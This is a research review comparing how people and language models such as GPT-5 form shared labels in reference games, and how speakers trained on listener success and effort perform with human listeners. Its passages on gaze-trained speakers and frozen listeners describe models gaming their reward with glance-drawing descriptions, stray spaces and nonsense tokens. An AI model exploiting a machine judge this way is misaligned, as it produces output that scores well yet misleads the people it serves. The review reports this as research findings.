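The researchers tested three models. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision read the tags correctly only 19% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o often revealed the tag in difficult rounds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, did well enough, so the researchers ran 45 pairs of it. Both copies in each pair had access to everything said and shown in earlier rounds, so missing records can't explain the results.

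| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 3,288 | 905 |
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.79% | 95.03% |
| Turns per success | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Words per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Informant's words at the first mention of a piece | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Informant's words at the second mention | 15.3 | 69.1 |

People nearly halved their descriptions the second time a piece came up, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by less than 4%. By the middle of a session, people used about half as many content words per round as at the start, and near the end about 30% as many. GPT-5 stayed at around 90% of its starting number. GPT-5 had fewer chances to shorten its descriptions, because its sessions were shorter and each piece came up only 1.7 times on average, but that can't explain the difference at the second mention.

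GPT-5's low number of turns is weak evidence of efficiency, because the rules left little room for improvement. The informant had to describe the piece and the guesser had to announce that it knew the answer, so each success took at least two turns. Human guessers could click without speaking, and in 31% of rounds the recordings contain no turn from the guesser. People began with about five turns per success and needed about two by the middle of the session. Overall, people used about 21 words per round and GPT-5 pairs used about 129.

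GPT-5 also succeeded less often as its sessions went on. Wang and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure tripled with each standard deviation increase in round number. The failures were probably rounds in which the informant gave away a tag, because exactly 45 of the 905 rounds failed, each of the 45 sessions ended with such a leak, and a wrong guess only prolongs a round. Wang and colleagues instead connect the decline to a failure to benefit from shared history, which matters most in late rounds.

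The leaks, in which GPT-5 broke the rule about tags, did become more common as the conversation grew longer. In the first 20 rounds of each session, 24 of 648 rounds failed (3.7%), compared with 21 of 257 (8.2%) in later rounds. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the guesser had stopped understanding the descriptions.

### Partners who never talked to each other

The two copies of GPT-5 used many of the same words, which could pass for a conceptual pact. It could also happen because the same model was describing the same shapes. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues assembled artificial pairs from the records of real ones:

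1. They took a round from one pair, with its target.
2. They searched the other pairs for a round with the same target at nearly the same point in the session, preferring one with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. They put the two rounds together as if they came from one pair, and repeated this for the other rounds.

The members of an assembled pair both have experience with the target, but they did not gain it together. Assembled pairs should therefore share few words if partners share words because they have talked to each other, and about as many as real pairs if the words come from the task or from training.

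The researchers grouped near-identical expressions, such as "angular piece" and "angular shape", and calculated the share of turns that contained at least one expression both partners used. For GPT-5, the share was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in assembled pairs. For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were 6.85 times higher in real pairs. About one turn in five in real human pairs contained one, and the share rose from about 10% in the first rounds to more than 30% by the thirtieth. The 21 assembled human pairs had only 14 shared expressions among them.

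GPT-5's long descriptions explain both its success and its overlap. It called one piece a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", which is enough to distinguish it from the other 19 without any earlier conversation. Another copy of GPT-5 describing the same piece will tend to mention the crown, rectangle and notch too, whoever its partner is.

Length also inflates the measure itself. If each word has a chance q of belonging to a shared expression, the chance that a turn of n words contains at least one is

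1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in fifteen, this is 38% for a 7-word turn and 98% for a 59-word turn. GPT-5 would therefore score close to the maximum even if it shared words at the same rate as people, which leaves no room for a difference between real and assembled pairs. Counting the shared expressions does show a difference, with 5.7 per round in real GPT-5 pairs and 3.4 in assembled ones. Part of this difference comes from length, since the real pairs played 20 rounds on average and the assembled ones 12, which gave expressions less time to recur. It is therefore safer to conclude that shared history had little effect on GPT-5's wording than that it had none.

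The human comparison also has a flaw. All the GPT-5 pairs saw screens from a single human session, so the assembled pairs describe exactly the same piece. In the assembled human pairs, the pieces match only in outline, so one person may have described a red piece and the other a blue one. This lowers their overlap for a reason unrelated to history. The human difference is so large that it would probably remain without this flaw.

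### Four ways of scoring common ground

PhotoBook results are similar. Imai and colleagues had each model play 50 games against a copy of itself and scored the dialogues on efficiency (points, words and turns), how well the words match the picture, how far partners stabilise their wording, and how closely the dialogues as a whole resemble human ones. The last measure compares the average distance between a human dialogue and a model dialogue with the average distances within each group, so a lower value means a closer resemblance.

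| Players | Points out of 18 | Words per game | Distance from human dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 338 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 800 | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.52 | 428 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 806 | 63% |

All three models differed from people on at least three of the four measures, and the most successful model was not the most human-like. GPT-4o mini scored fewer points than GPT-4.1, but its points rose from round to round, as people's did, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell. As the game went on, people's descriptions matched the pictures less closely because people dropped details that their partner no longer needed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's descriptions matched the pictures more closely.

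When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the advantage it got from copying its partner fell from 1.10 points per round to 0.26. The same prompt said that shorter dialogues would score higher, and GPT-4.1 reduced its word count more steadily, though still by less than people did.

Imai and colleagues suggest three reasons why the models behave differently from people. Their training data contain millions of captions for single images and almost no long collaborative conversations, so they learn to list visual details. Training on human feedback tends to reward agreeable answers, which may lead models to copy each other's guesses. Producing extra words also takes a model almost no effort, so there is little pressure to be brief. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. It also had no assembled pairs, so it couldn't show whether a model's wording stabilised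 because the model had adjusted to its partner or because it was repeating itself.

### When one of the partners is a person

A copy of the same model is an unusually easy partner because it was trained on the same text and processes images in the same way. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested every combination of people and GPT-5.2. The director described twelve baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out of a larger set. Both could type as many messages as they liked, and they repeated the task four times with the same baskets in a new order.

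| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points |

In the first round, people did about as well with GPT-5.2's descriptions as with another person's, so its long descriptions worked for new partners. Accuracy then fell sharply. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described one that the matcher had already placed, and it kept introducing new words for baskets that the pair had already identified.

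In one published conversation, the matcher pointed out that two baskets fitted GPT-5.2's description, and GPT-5.2 distinguished them by the narrower band below the rim. In the next round, it described the same basket in much the same way as before, and the matcher had to ask four more questions about the band. A human director would probably have started with the detail that had resolved the confusion. On average, people rated GPT-5.2 below 3 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, and rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88.

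The researchers ran a few more games with other models, at most two per combination. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 began at 25% or 33%, depending on which was the director, while two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro began at 83% to 92% and ended at 50%. These are too few games to rank the models, but the results suggest that a model's success with a copy of itself is a poor predictor of its success with other models.

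Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with tangrams in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Partners took turns describing ten humanoid figures, five times each. The human participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 |
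| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The GPT-5 pairs learned something, since they started far below people and ended above them. They received feedback after every guess and reused the wording that had worked. But they never dropped the words they no longer needed, and each copy may have learned only which descriptions distinguish these ten figures, rather than anything about its partner. An assembled-pair control, or a change of partner halfway through, would have shown whether the learning was specific to the partner.

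The mixed pairs failed partly because people and GPT-5 describe the figures differently. Pairs of people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater" (68% of descriptions). Only 5% of the descriptions between copies of GPT-5 were purely analogical, and the rest were geometric or mixed. GPT-5 also adjusted its wording less in response to a human listener's success. Speakers in every other combination kept their wording more closely after a success than after a failure, but GPT-5 showed no reliable difference when it described figures to a person.

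### Brevity on request

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. In its games with people, messages became about as short as those between two people. Accuracy rose a little but remained well below that of human pairs. Short labels are therefore not enough for accurate communication if the listener would not have chosen the same ones.

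The two research groups had reached apparently opposite conclusions about pairs of models, so members of both ran a joint experiment, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They had two copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 play five rounds of the basket game. One prompt told the director to be "concise but informative". The other told it to keep descriptions as short as possible, with only one or two words in later rounds, and claimed that its partner was waiting as each character arrived.

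With the general prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The forceful prompt cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5's descriptions shrank from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the last, with labels such as "bunny red eye". It repeated its labels from round to round, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5% in the last round, perhaps partly because some labels were too short to distinguish similar baskets. The director could evidently produce pact-like labels, but it did so because it was prompted to, whether or not the conversation showed that the matcher was ready for them. Training can also produce brevity if it rewards short messages as well as successful ones.

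This experiment also suggests that the falling accuracy in the first basket study may have come from the study's setup. There, GPT-5.2 could read the earlier conversations but no longer see the pictures they referred to. The joint experiment supplied the old pictures, and accuracy stayed high with both prompts. The researchers also made other corrections to the program, so the missing pictures may not be the whole explanation. The verbosity remained after these changes.

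The two prompts differ both in their demands for brevity and in the kind of written reasoning they require before each message, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. It also didn't include people, and its researchers warn that using short labels early may hinder a partner who sees an object from another perspective. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these studies. They don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs coordinated well with strangers in the kitchen game.

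### Success without a shared meaning

A listener can choose correctly without taking the message as the speaker meant it. In the game with lights and switches, Kondylidis and colleagues checked whether the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver if it had received its own signal. After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the full reward every time, but the two actions matched in only 49% of rounds, because in many pairs the sender and receiver had settled on opposite meanings.

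Adding agents alone did not help. When three agents learned together but two of them never met, the population again earned almost the full reward, but the receiver acted as the sender intended only half of the time. Once the two could meet, the average reward was still only 0.71 out of 1 after another 10,000 rounds. Four agents with similar restrictions did no better. When all three could play with one another from the start, the receiver acted as the sender intended 98% of the time, because no agent could keep a separate habit for each partner.

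The agents with the switches and the GPT-5 pairs both scored well with their original partners, but changing partners reveals how they differ. The agents' code worked only within the pair, so it failed with a new partner. GPT-5's wording hardly depended on the pair, so a new partner with the same training would probably have done just as well. Wang and colleagues didn't test that, since their assembled pairs never played the game and have no success rate.

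Scores are less likely to mislead in ordinary reference games, because both players see the same objects and often learn whether the choice was right. But a round can still succeed after a bad message. In one conversation between two copies of GPT-5.2, the director described an oval, dark basket when the target was a picnic basket. The matcher still placed the picnic basket correctly, so the round counted as a success.

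Models also have trouble judging whether two other people understand each other. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, gave open vision-language models 13,077 expressions from Map Task conversations and asked whether both partners had the same landmark in mind. With the text alone, the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 68% of the cases where the partners had different landmarks in mind. When it also saw both partners' maps, its overall results improved, but it recognised only 52% of those cases. Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect, while blank or unrelated maps did not.

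The model apparently treated a landmark that both partners could have meant as one that they had agreed on. These models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and some showed the bias more than others. A speaker with the same tendency would overestimate what its listener knows, for instance by assuming that a novice who can see the broccoli also knows its name.

### What a long description does for a novice

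A speaker can help a less informed listener without estimating what the listener doesn't know. Suppose a target has five features, and understanding a clue about any one of them is enough to find it. An informed listener understands each clue 95% of the time and a novice 40% of the time. If these chances are independent and nobody guesses, the results are as follows.

| Invented example | Message with one clue | Message with all five clues |
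|---|---|---|
| Informed listener | 95% | almost 100% |
| Novice | 40% | 92% |
| Accuracy gap | 55 points | 8 points |

The novice gains 52 points and the informed listener 5, so the two-by-two test gives a difference of 47 points. But the speaker sent both the same long message, and the difference arises because the informed listener had almost no room to improve.

GPT-5's descriptions are somewhat like the five-clue message. They name colours, shapes and positions in common words, so a listener who misses one detail can use another. For a picture of broccoli, such a speaker might write "broccoli" but also mention green clumps, a white plate and a fork. This fits the first-round result with baskets, when people found 85% of them from GPT-5.2's descriptions even though they had no history together.

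The advantage disappears when one gap in the listener's knowledge affects every clue. A listener trained only on food receives "bus", "windscreen" and "bumper" as the same unknown word, and a patient may know none of five medical terms. More words from the same field then help very little, so the speaker has to change the kind of words it uses. The tangram games suggest that a difference in perspective can have a similar effect, because GPT-5's geometric details were of limited use to people who saw the shapes as dancers and skaters.

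Long messages also take the listener more time, and a novice may not know which of 70 words to rely on. An informed partner spends the same time on details it doesn't need. People avoid this by starting with a fuller description and dropping parts as the partner shows understanding, which requires attention to that partner.

Ekpo and colleagues varied what the listener knew in their work on requests for help, but none of the studies with GPT models did. A direct test would show GPT-5 that a listener fails whenever a particular word is essential, then compare its next descriptions with those it writes for a listener who understands the word. If both listeners receive the same 70-word description, any benefit to the novice comes from its length.

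## Speakers trained on listeners' success and effort

In the basket game, GPT-5.5 shortened its descriptions because it was prompted to. A speaker can also learn to be brief if its training accounts for the listener's effort as well as their choice. Two recent studies trained vision-language models this way and tested them on people. Neither study varied what the listeners knew, so the results show how speakers trade success against effort, but not whether they adapt to listeners who know less.

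### The shortest message that works

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, without collecting any new conversations between people. In each simulated game, one copy of the model played the speaker and another the listener. The game used four similar pictures, and each was the target five times. Both players saw a record of the earlier turns, including the listener's guesses. For every target, the speaker wrote four candidate messages, and the listener guessed a picture for each. The program then picked one of these messages at random and added it and its guess to the record, whether or not the guess was right.

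The candidates then became training data. The researchers paired better messages with worse ones and adjusted the speaker to make the better one in each pair more likely. An invented example shows how much depends on the definition of "better":

| Candidate message | Words | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog catching a yellow frisbee in a park" | 10 | Right |
| "Dog catching a yellow frisbee" | 5 | Right |
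| "Dog in a park" | 4 | Wrong |
| "The catch" | 2 | Wrong |

If only success counts, the two right messages are equally good, and both are better than the wrong ones. Long messages succeed more often, so this rule tends to make the speaker wordier. If success and effort both count, the shortest right message, with five words, is better than the other three. The researchers also tried counting effort alone, which makes "the catch" the best message even though it fails.

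These comparisons never involve earlier turns, so the speaker gets no direct reward for shortening a description it has used before. The shortening depends on the listener, who may be able to find the picture from "the catch" once the record shows "dog catching a yellow frisbee" beside its target. "The catch" then becomes the shortest message that works.

### Faster answers from people

The researchers tested the trained speakers on people recruited online. Each person played two games of 20 turns, one with the speaker trained on listeners' success and effort and one with a comparison speaker. The results come from 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams.

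| Speaker trained on success and cost | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Change in message length during the game | −41% | −29% |
| Change in listeners' success during the game | +16% | +27% |
| Listeners' speed at the fourth repetition, compared with a speaker that does not adapt | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The speaker trained on success alone reached higher accuracy, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. The speaker trained on effort alone had only a machine listener, GPT-5 mini, whose accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

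Listeners answered faster partly because they had fewer words to read. Consistent wording also seems to help, since people took longer to answer human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. The time saved was not obvious to the listeners. In the games with photographs, they rated all the speakers highly and had no clear preference.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used human examples to teach models to be brief. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words, and trained models to prefer the shorter wording to a repeat of the original. Nearly half of the training pairs taught the models to prefer the full description for a first mention, because the partner would not yet know what the short label meant. In a word game, their version of Gemma 2 shortened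 its messages by 26% over six rounds, from 42 characters to 31, while people ended at 17.

### Where a listener looks as the words arrive

Counting words treats every word as an equal burden. Wright and Suhr instead estimated how each word affects the listener. Their speaker receives a photograph with a red box around one object, and the listener has to point to that object in the same photograph without the box, where anything else could be a distractor.

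The researchers started with about 17,000 eye-tracking recordings of people who looked at a photograph while listening to a description of something in it. They matched each word to the last place the person looked before the next word, allowing a fifth of a second for hearing. They then trained Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the next point of gaze from the photograph, the words so far and the earlier points. On recordings not used in training, the predicted gaze ended on the thing described 84% of the time.

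The researchers tried several ways to turn this prediction into a reward. One of them scores each word by how far it moves the gaze towards the target:

reward for word t = [d(t − 1) − d(t)] / d(0)

Here d(t) is the distance between the gaze and the target's box after word t, and d(0) is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 400 pixels away and the message is "man in pink shirt". If the distance is 300 after "man" and "in", and 0 after "pink" and "shirt", the rewards for the four words are 0.25, 0, 0.75 and 0. The rewards add up to 1 − d(last)/d(0), which can't exceed 1, so extra words can't raise the total once the gaze has reached the box.

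Another version rewarded every word in the message if the predicted gaze landed on the target at any point. For comparison, the researchers trained speakers with an ordinary Molmo listener. In the "outcome only" version, this listener pointed to an object once, after reading the whole message. In the other versions, it pointed after each word.

The speakers were tested on 200 pictures from each of four collections. People heard a speech program read each description aloud and clicked on the object they thought it described. A description succeeded if at least two of three listeners clicked inside the box around the correct object.

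| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, any look at the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze, distance to the target | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Outcome only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary listener, any hit | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Two different speakers produced the rise in success to 80.0% and the fall in message length to 4.0 words, which the paper's summary reports in one sentence. The speaker that reached 80.0% gained 4.8 points with messages of 9.5 words. The speaker that got down to 4.0 words cut its messages by three quarters and succeeded about as often as before. Training on the outcome alone raised success by 10.8 points, but the messages were longer than the untrained model's.

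Among the trained speakers, higher accuracy generally came with longer messages. Human descriptions were more accurate than any of the trained speakers' messages and averaged only 3.4 words, so this trade-off reflects the models' limited skill at choosing words. Accuracy also doesn't measure the extra time listeners spend on long messages. They took over four seconds longer with the 24-word messages than with the 9.5-word ones, and their success rate was 5 points higher.

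The gaze recordings may matter less than the way the researchers scored each word. A speaker trained with the ordinary Molmo listener and the same distance reward also wrote short messages, averaging 4.4 words, and succeeded with people 73.9% of the time. When the researchers used a gaze model that predicted only the final point, messages grew to about 21 words.

Simpler methods were also competitive in tests with a machine listener, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Adding a small penalty per word to the outcome reward halved message length and lowered success by less than a percentage point. Training on about 90 human-written descriptions produced messages averaging 3.3 words that succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the best gaze-trained speaker. The gaze rewards did not transfer reliably to two other models. For one, LLaVA-1.5, the distance reward lowered success from 28% to 21%.

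### When the machine understands and people do not

Qwen2.5-VL may not be a fair judge, even though it had no part in the training. The table shows how much each speaker improved on the untrained Molmo, in percentage points, as judged by Qwen and by people.

| Speaker | Qwen | People |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +16.3 | +10.8 |
| Gaze, any look at the target | +6.1 | +4.8 |
| Gaze, distance to the target | +5.7 | +0.3 |
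| Ordinary listener, distance to the target | +6.5 | −1.3 |
| Gaze, words up to the first look at the target | +8.6 | −1.9 |

Qwen's success rates were lower than people's, partly because it had to draw a box closely matching the target's. But measuring success with Qwen overstated the improvement with people in every row. People's success fell in the last two rows, but by little enough to be chance, since 800 descriptions give a standard error of about 1.5 points. Still, the gains measured with Qwen for those two speakers did not appear with people.

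The speaker in the last row had the best combined score for accuracy and length with Qwen. Its reward covered the words up to the moment the predicted gaze first reached the target, even if the gaze then moved away. When the researchers checked, the gaze stayed on the target only 37% of the time. They suspect that the speaker had learned to write descriptions that draw a glance to the target without identifying it.

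The speaker trained with the ordinary listener and the distance reward added extra spaces to 53% of its messages, sometimes inside a word, which garbled the speech that people heard. They asked to see the written text in 9% of trials with this speaker, compared with 5% for the untrained one. Wright and Suhr think the spaces gave the machine listener extra chances to find the target without adding any meaning. Like the ungrammatical sentence about bookshelves in the PhotoBook study, these messages worked on a network for reasons that would not help a person.

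Earlier experiments had shown that when a speaker and listener learn together, the speaker's messages can become unintelligible to people. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained speakers to distinguish two clip-art scenes. A speaker that learned only from the game reached 98% accuracy with the listener it had trained with. People who received its messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

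Using real English did not fully solve the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested a speaker that could only choose among human-written captions of the target. As they let more parts of the two networks adapt to each other, success with the machine listener rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The machine listener still chose correctly, presumably because the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as that Mike has a yellow hat. The researchers call this pragmatic drift, in which the sentence is fluent and true but the listener no longer interprets it in the ordinary way.

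Freezing the listener prevents the two networks from developing a code together, but the speaker can still exploit the listener's mistakes. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a frozen listener could pick it out. When the speaker could use a vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, it succeeded in 94% of new games with that listener but only 36% with another listener, where chance was 33%. Only 1% of the word pieces it used came from ordinary descriptions of the shapes.

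This happened because the listener was overconfident. When it received words it had never seen, it chose a picture with near certainty instead of being unsure, and the speaker learned which nonsense produced which choice. Rewarding the speaker for the average response of up to 30 separately trained listeners fixed the problem. These listeners all understood normal descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense no longer earned a high reward. With 30 listeners, the share of relevant word pieces rose to 48%, and the gap between familiar and new listeners closed.

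Several listeners can still share the same mistake. *Know What You Don't Know* (2019) warns that a listener trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the speaker. If both networks mistake a cat for a dog, the listener will understand "the brown dog", but a person will be confused. Prompting has the same weakness as training. Jones and colleagues refined their prompt for short descriptions in games between copies of GPT-5. The copies became brief and highly accurate, but the same prompt did not close the gap in accuracy when GPT-5 played with people.

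Machine listeners can also understand too little. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave open models messages people had written for one another. With single patches of colour, the best model found 87.5% of the targets, and people found 90.0%. With three-by-three grids of colours, the figures were 66.5% and 92.7%. The models tended to confuse a position inside a grid with the position of the grid itself, so "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue" led them to choose the grid on the right. A speaker trained on such a listener might learn to avoid position words that people would find useful.

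### Short messages and a listener who lacks the concept

Both main studies used informed machine listeners. Vaduguru and colleagues built the listener from the same model as the speaker. Wright and Suhr's gaze model learned only from recordings in which the person had found the target, so it had no examples of a listener who failed to find it. The shortest message that works is therefore the shortest one that works for somebody who knows what the speaker knows. In the broccoli game, "broccoli by the fork" would be better than "green clumps by the fork" because it is one word shorter, but it saves that word by using "broccoli", the one word the novice doesn't know.

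A penalty for length can make messages too short for novices if the speaker trains only with informed listeners. In the earlier invented example, a message has up to five clues, and an informed listener understands each clue 95% of the time and a novice 40%. Suppose each clue carries a penalty equal to 2 points of accuracy. The best message then has two clues for the informed listener and all five for the novice. A speaker trained only with informed listeners would send the novice two clues, and the novice would find the target 64% of the time instead of 92%. With the same penalty, a speaker trained with novices should learn to send all five.

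Some short messages would suit a novice well. Wright and Suhr's speaker with the distance reward described a bowl of sauce only as "Bottom-left", which a listener can follow without knowing what the object is. It was the only trained speaker that, like people, relied mostly on position words. Such words help only when both partners see the same layout, and the tangram directors and matchers did not.

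Labels that a pair has shortened over many rounds may also be clearer to outsiders than they look. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues report that people who had not taken part in a game could interpret the labels other pairs had developed. However, being new to a game is a different disadvantage from not knowing a word or concept.

A speaker whose first message is too short could recover by saying more after a failure. Hua and colleagues note that their training doesn't cover this kind of adaptation. The speaker trained on success and effort receives a record of the listener's wrong guesses, and some occurred in its simulated games, so it may have learned to expand a message that failed. Vaduguru and colleagues did not examine this separately. Their method could be extended to novices by simulating listeners that lack particular concepts and checking whether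 the speaker drops the word "broccoli" for those listeners but keeps it for others.

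## The same help request read by informed and uninformed people

In nearly all the studies of trained speakers, the listener who knew less was a neural network. Ekpo and colleagues used human listeners instead. They imagined a broken-down robot that has to ask someone nearby for help. "Fetch the LiDAR sensor from the storage closet" is enough for a person who recognises the sensor and knows where the closet is. Anyone else needs directions and a description of the sensor, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers sent the same written request to people with and without such information and recorded whether they completed the task.

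### Four tasks and no chance to ask

The study ran as a browser game. In each round, a speaker sees the robot's goal and all the reference information, and writes one request. A listener reads the request and tries to carry it out. The listener has either the reference information or only the request:

| Task | What the listener does | What only informed listeners see |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Drives the robot to a hidden goal | Which key moves the robot in which direction |
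| Hardware repair | Connects two robot parts | The names of the parts |
| Object retrieval | Finds an object in a building and picks it up | Room and object names from the start |
| Navigation and repair | Finds the right room, then connects two parts | Room and part names |

The part names are invented words such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", so no one could already know them. This was a sensible precaution, because many participants worked or studied in computing, engineering or robotics, and the uninformed listeners rated themselves slightly more familiar with robots than the informed ones did. "Informed" and "uninformed" refer only to what participants were shown on screen.

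The 240 participants were divided into 62 speakers, 53 informed listeners and 125 uninformed listeners. In the first three tasks, the researchers told speakers what a listener might lack, but not which kind of listener would read the request. In the fourth, they told speakers that both kinds would read it. Speakers therefore had reason to write requests that would work for both.

Unlike the New York novices whom Isaacs and Clark studied, listeners couldn't ask questions. If they could, the conversation might repair an incomplete request, and the result would no longer show how good the original wording was. Several people can also read the same text. The setup is less realistic, though, since a real helper would ask what a Vornak looks like. Listeners had three or four minutes per task and, when connecting parts, four attempts.

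### 321 requests with both kinds of listener

Speakers wrote 446 requests, and 321 of them reached at least one listener of each kind. Informed listeners succeeded with 76.9% of these requests and uninformed listeners with 60.1%, a gap of 16.8 points. The pairs of results divide as follows:

| | Uninformed listener succeeded | Uninformed listener failed |
|---|---|---|
| Informed listener succeeded | 167 | 80 |
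| Informed listener failed | 26 | 48 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 215 requests with which both listeners did equally well or badly. If the extra information made no difference, the two listeners would be equally likely to do better with each of the other 106, and the informed listener would do better with about 53. A split as uneven as 80 to 26 would then occur less than once in a million times. The 16.8-point gap is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of requests, (80 − 26)/321.

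For 66 requests, more than one listener of the same kind had played, so the researchers had to choose which result to use. They repeated the pairing 2,000 times, and the test showed a clear difference every time.

The test assumes that each pair is a separate piece of evidence, but every speaker wrote several requests and every listener played several rounds, so a few capable people in one group could produce many of the successes. Informed listeners still had about twice the odds of success in further tests that allowed for repeated speakers (p = 0.013) or repeated listeners (p = 0.029), and both differences were statistically significant. But a comparison of each listener's overall success rate found a difference between the groups that fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076).

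That last result is hard to interpret. The test compares every informed listener with every uninformed one and counts how often one group's listener does better. With all 53 and 125 listeners in the two groups, there would be 6,625 comparisons, about half of which would favour each group if there were no difference. The reported count of 550 would be overwhelming evidence of a gap if the test had covered everyone, so it must have covered far fewer people, which made a difference harder to detect. The evidence for the informed listeners' advantage is strong for these requests but weaker for people in general.

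Across all 1,302 rounds in the study, informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of their rounds and uninformed listeners in 47.9% of theirs. This gap of 28.3 points is much larger than the matched gap, but some requests went to only one group. Uninformed listeners played 937 rounds and informed listeners 365, and a request that many uninformed people read counts many times in the totals but once in the matched comparison. The matched gap is the better estimate of how much the missing information lowered success.

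### Names, descriptions and what a listener can find out

Hardware repair shows most clearly how the wording mattered. The researchers sorted its requests by whether they named the parts, described their visible features such as colour and shape, or did both:

| Request gives | Requests | Informed listeners | Uninformed listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% | 82 points |
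| Names and visible features | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% | 36 points |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% | 17 points |

Requests that gave both a name and a description did 51 points better than requests with names alone when the listener was uninformed, and 5 points better when the listener was informed. A speaker who doesn't know who is listening can include both with little downside. Descriptions without names had the smallest gap between informed and uninformed listeners, but the differences between the last two rows are small for so few requests. Speakers chose their own style, so those who thought to describe the parts may also have written better requests in other ways.

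The gap varied widely between tasks. With matched pairs, a simple measure is the number of requests with which only the informed listener succeeded, divided by the number with which only the uninformed one did:

| Task | Matched requests | Ratio | Can the listener find out what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware repair | 84 | 12.9 | No |
| Navigation and repair | 57 | 8.0 | Not the part names |
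| Teleoperation | 91 | 2.3 | Yes, by pressing keys |
| Object retrieval | 89 | 1.4 | Partly, by entering rooms |

The ratio for object retrieval could easily be due to chance. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that gaps shrink when people can fill them by exploring. Someone who doesn't know the controls can press a key and watch the robot move, but nobody can discover which part is the Vornak by experimenting. On this view, a request should focus on what the listener can't otherwise learn. The researchers don't conclude from these differences that one kind of missing information matters more than another, because the tasks also differ in how people complete them and in what they can find out along the way.

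Missing information also made the tasks feel harder. Uninformed listeners reported an average workload of 47.4 on the NASA Task Load Index, compared with 37.7 for informed listeners, and they scored higher on all six of its questions. People in both groups reported less workload when they found the request clearer (correlations of −0.68 and −0.60). Failing the task may explain part of this correlation, since a person who has just failed is likely to rate the request as unclear and the task as demanding.

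### Programs that choose among the requests

Ekpo and colleagues adapted their two automatic methods from earlier work on robots that ask for help. Both methods chose among requests that people had written. The first scores a request by how much of the task information it contains, regardless of how anyone will read it. The second uses a model that predicts whether a listener will succeed. They trained the model on rounds with informed and uninformed listeners, but its input didn't include which kind of listener it was predicting for.

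Each method chose one request for each of the game's eight layouts. The first method's requests worked well only for informed listeners. The second method's requests worked for both groups in four layouts, only for informed listeners in one, only for uninformed listeners in another, and for neither group in two, so each group succeeded in five of the eight. In one object retrieval layout, the first method's request had worked for both groups but the second method's worked for neither, a loss unrelated to any difference in knowledge.

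The second method resembles the generic simulator in the study by Takmaz and colleagues, but its training included people who lacked the information, which may be why it helped those people here. It still had to choose one request for everybody, so it could not keep a name for one reader and replace it for another.

### Requests written by three language models

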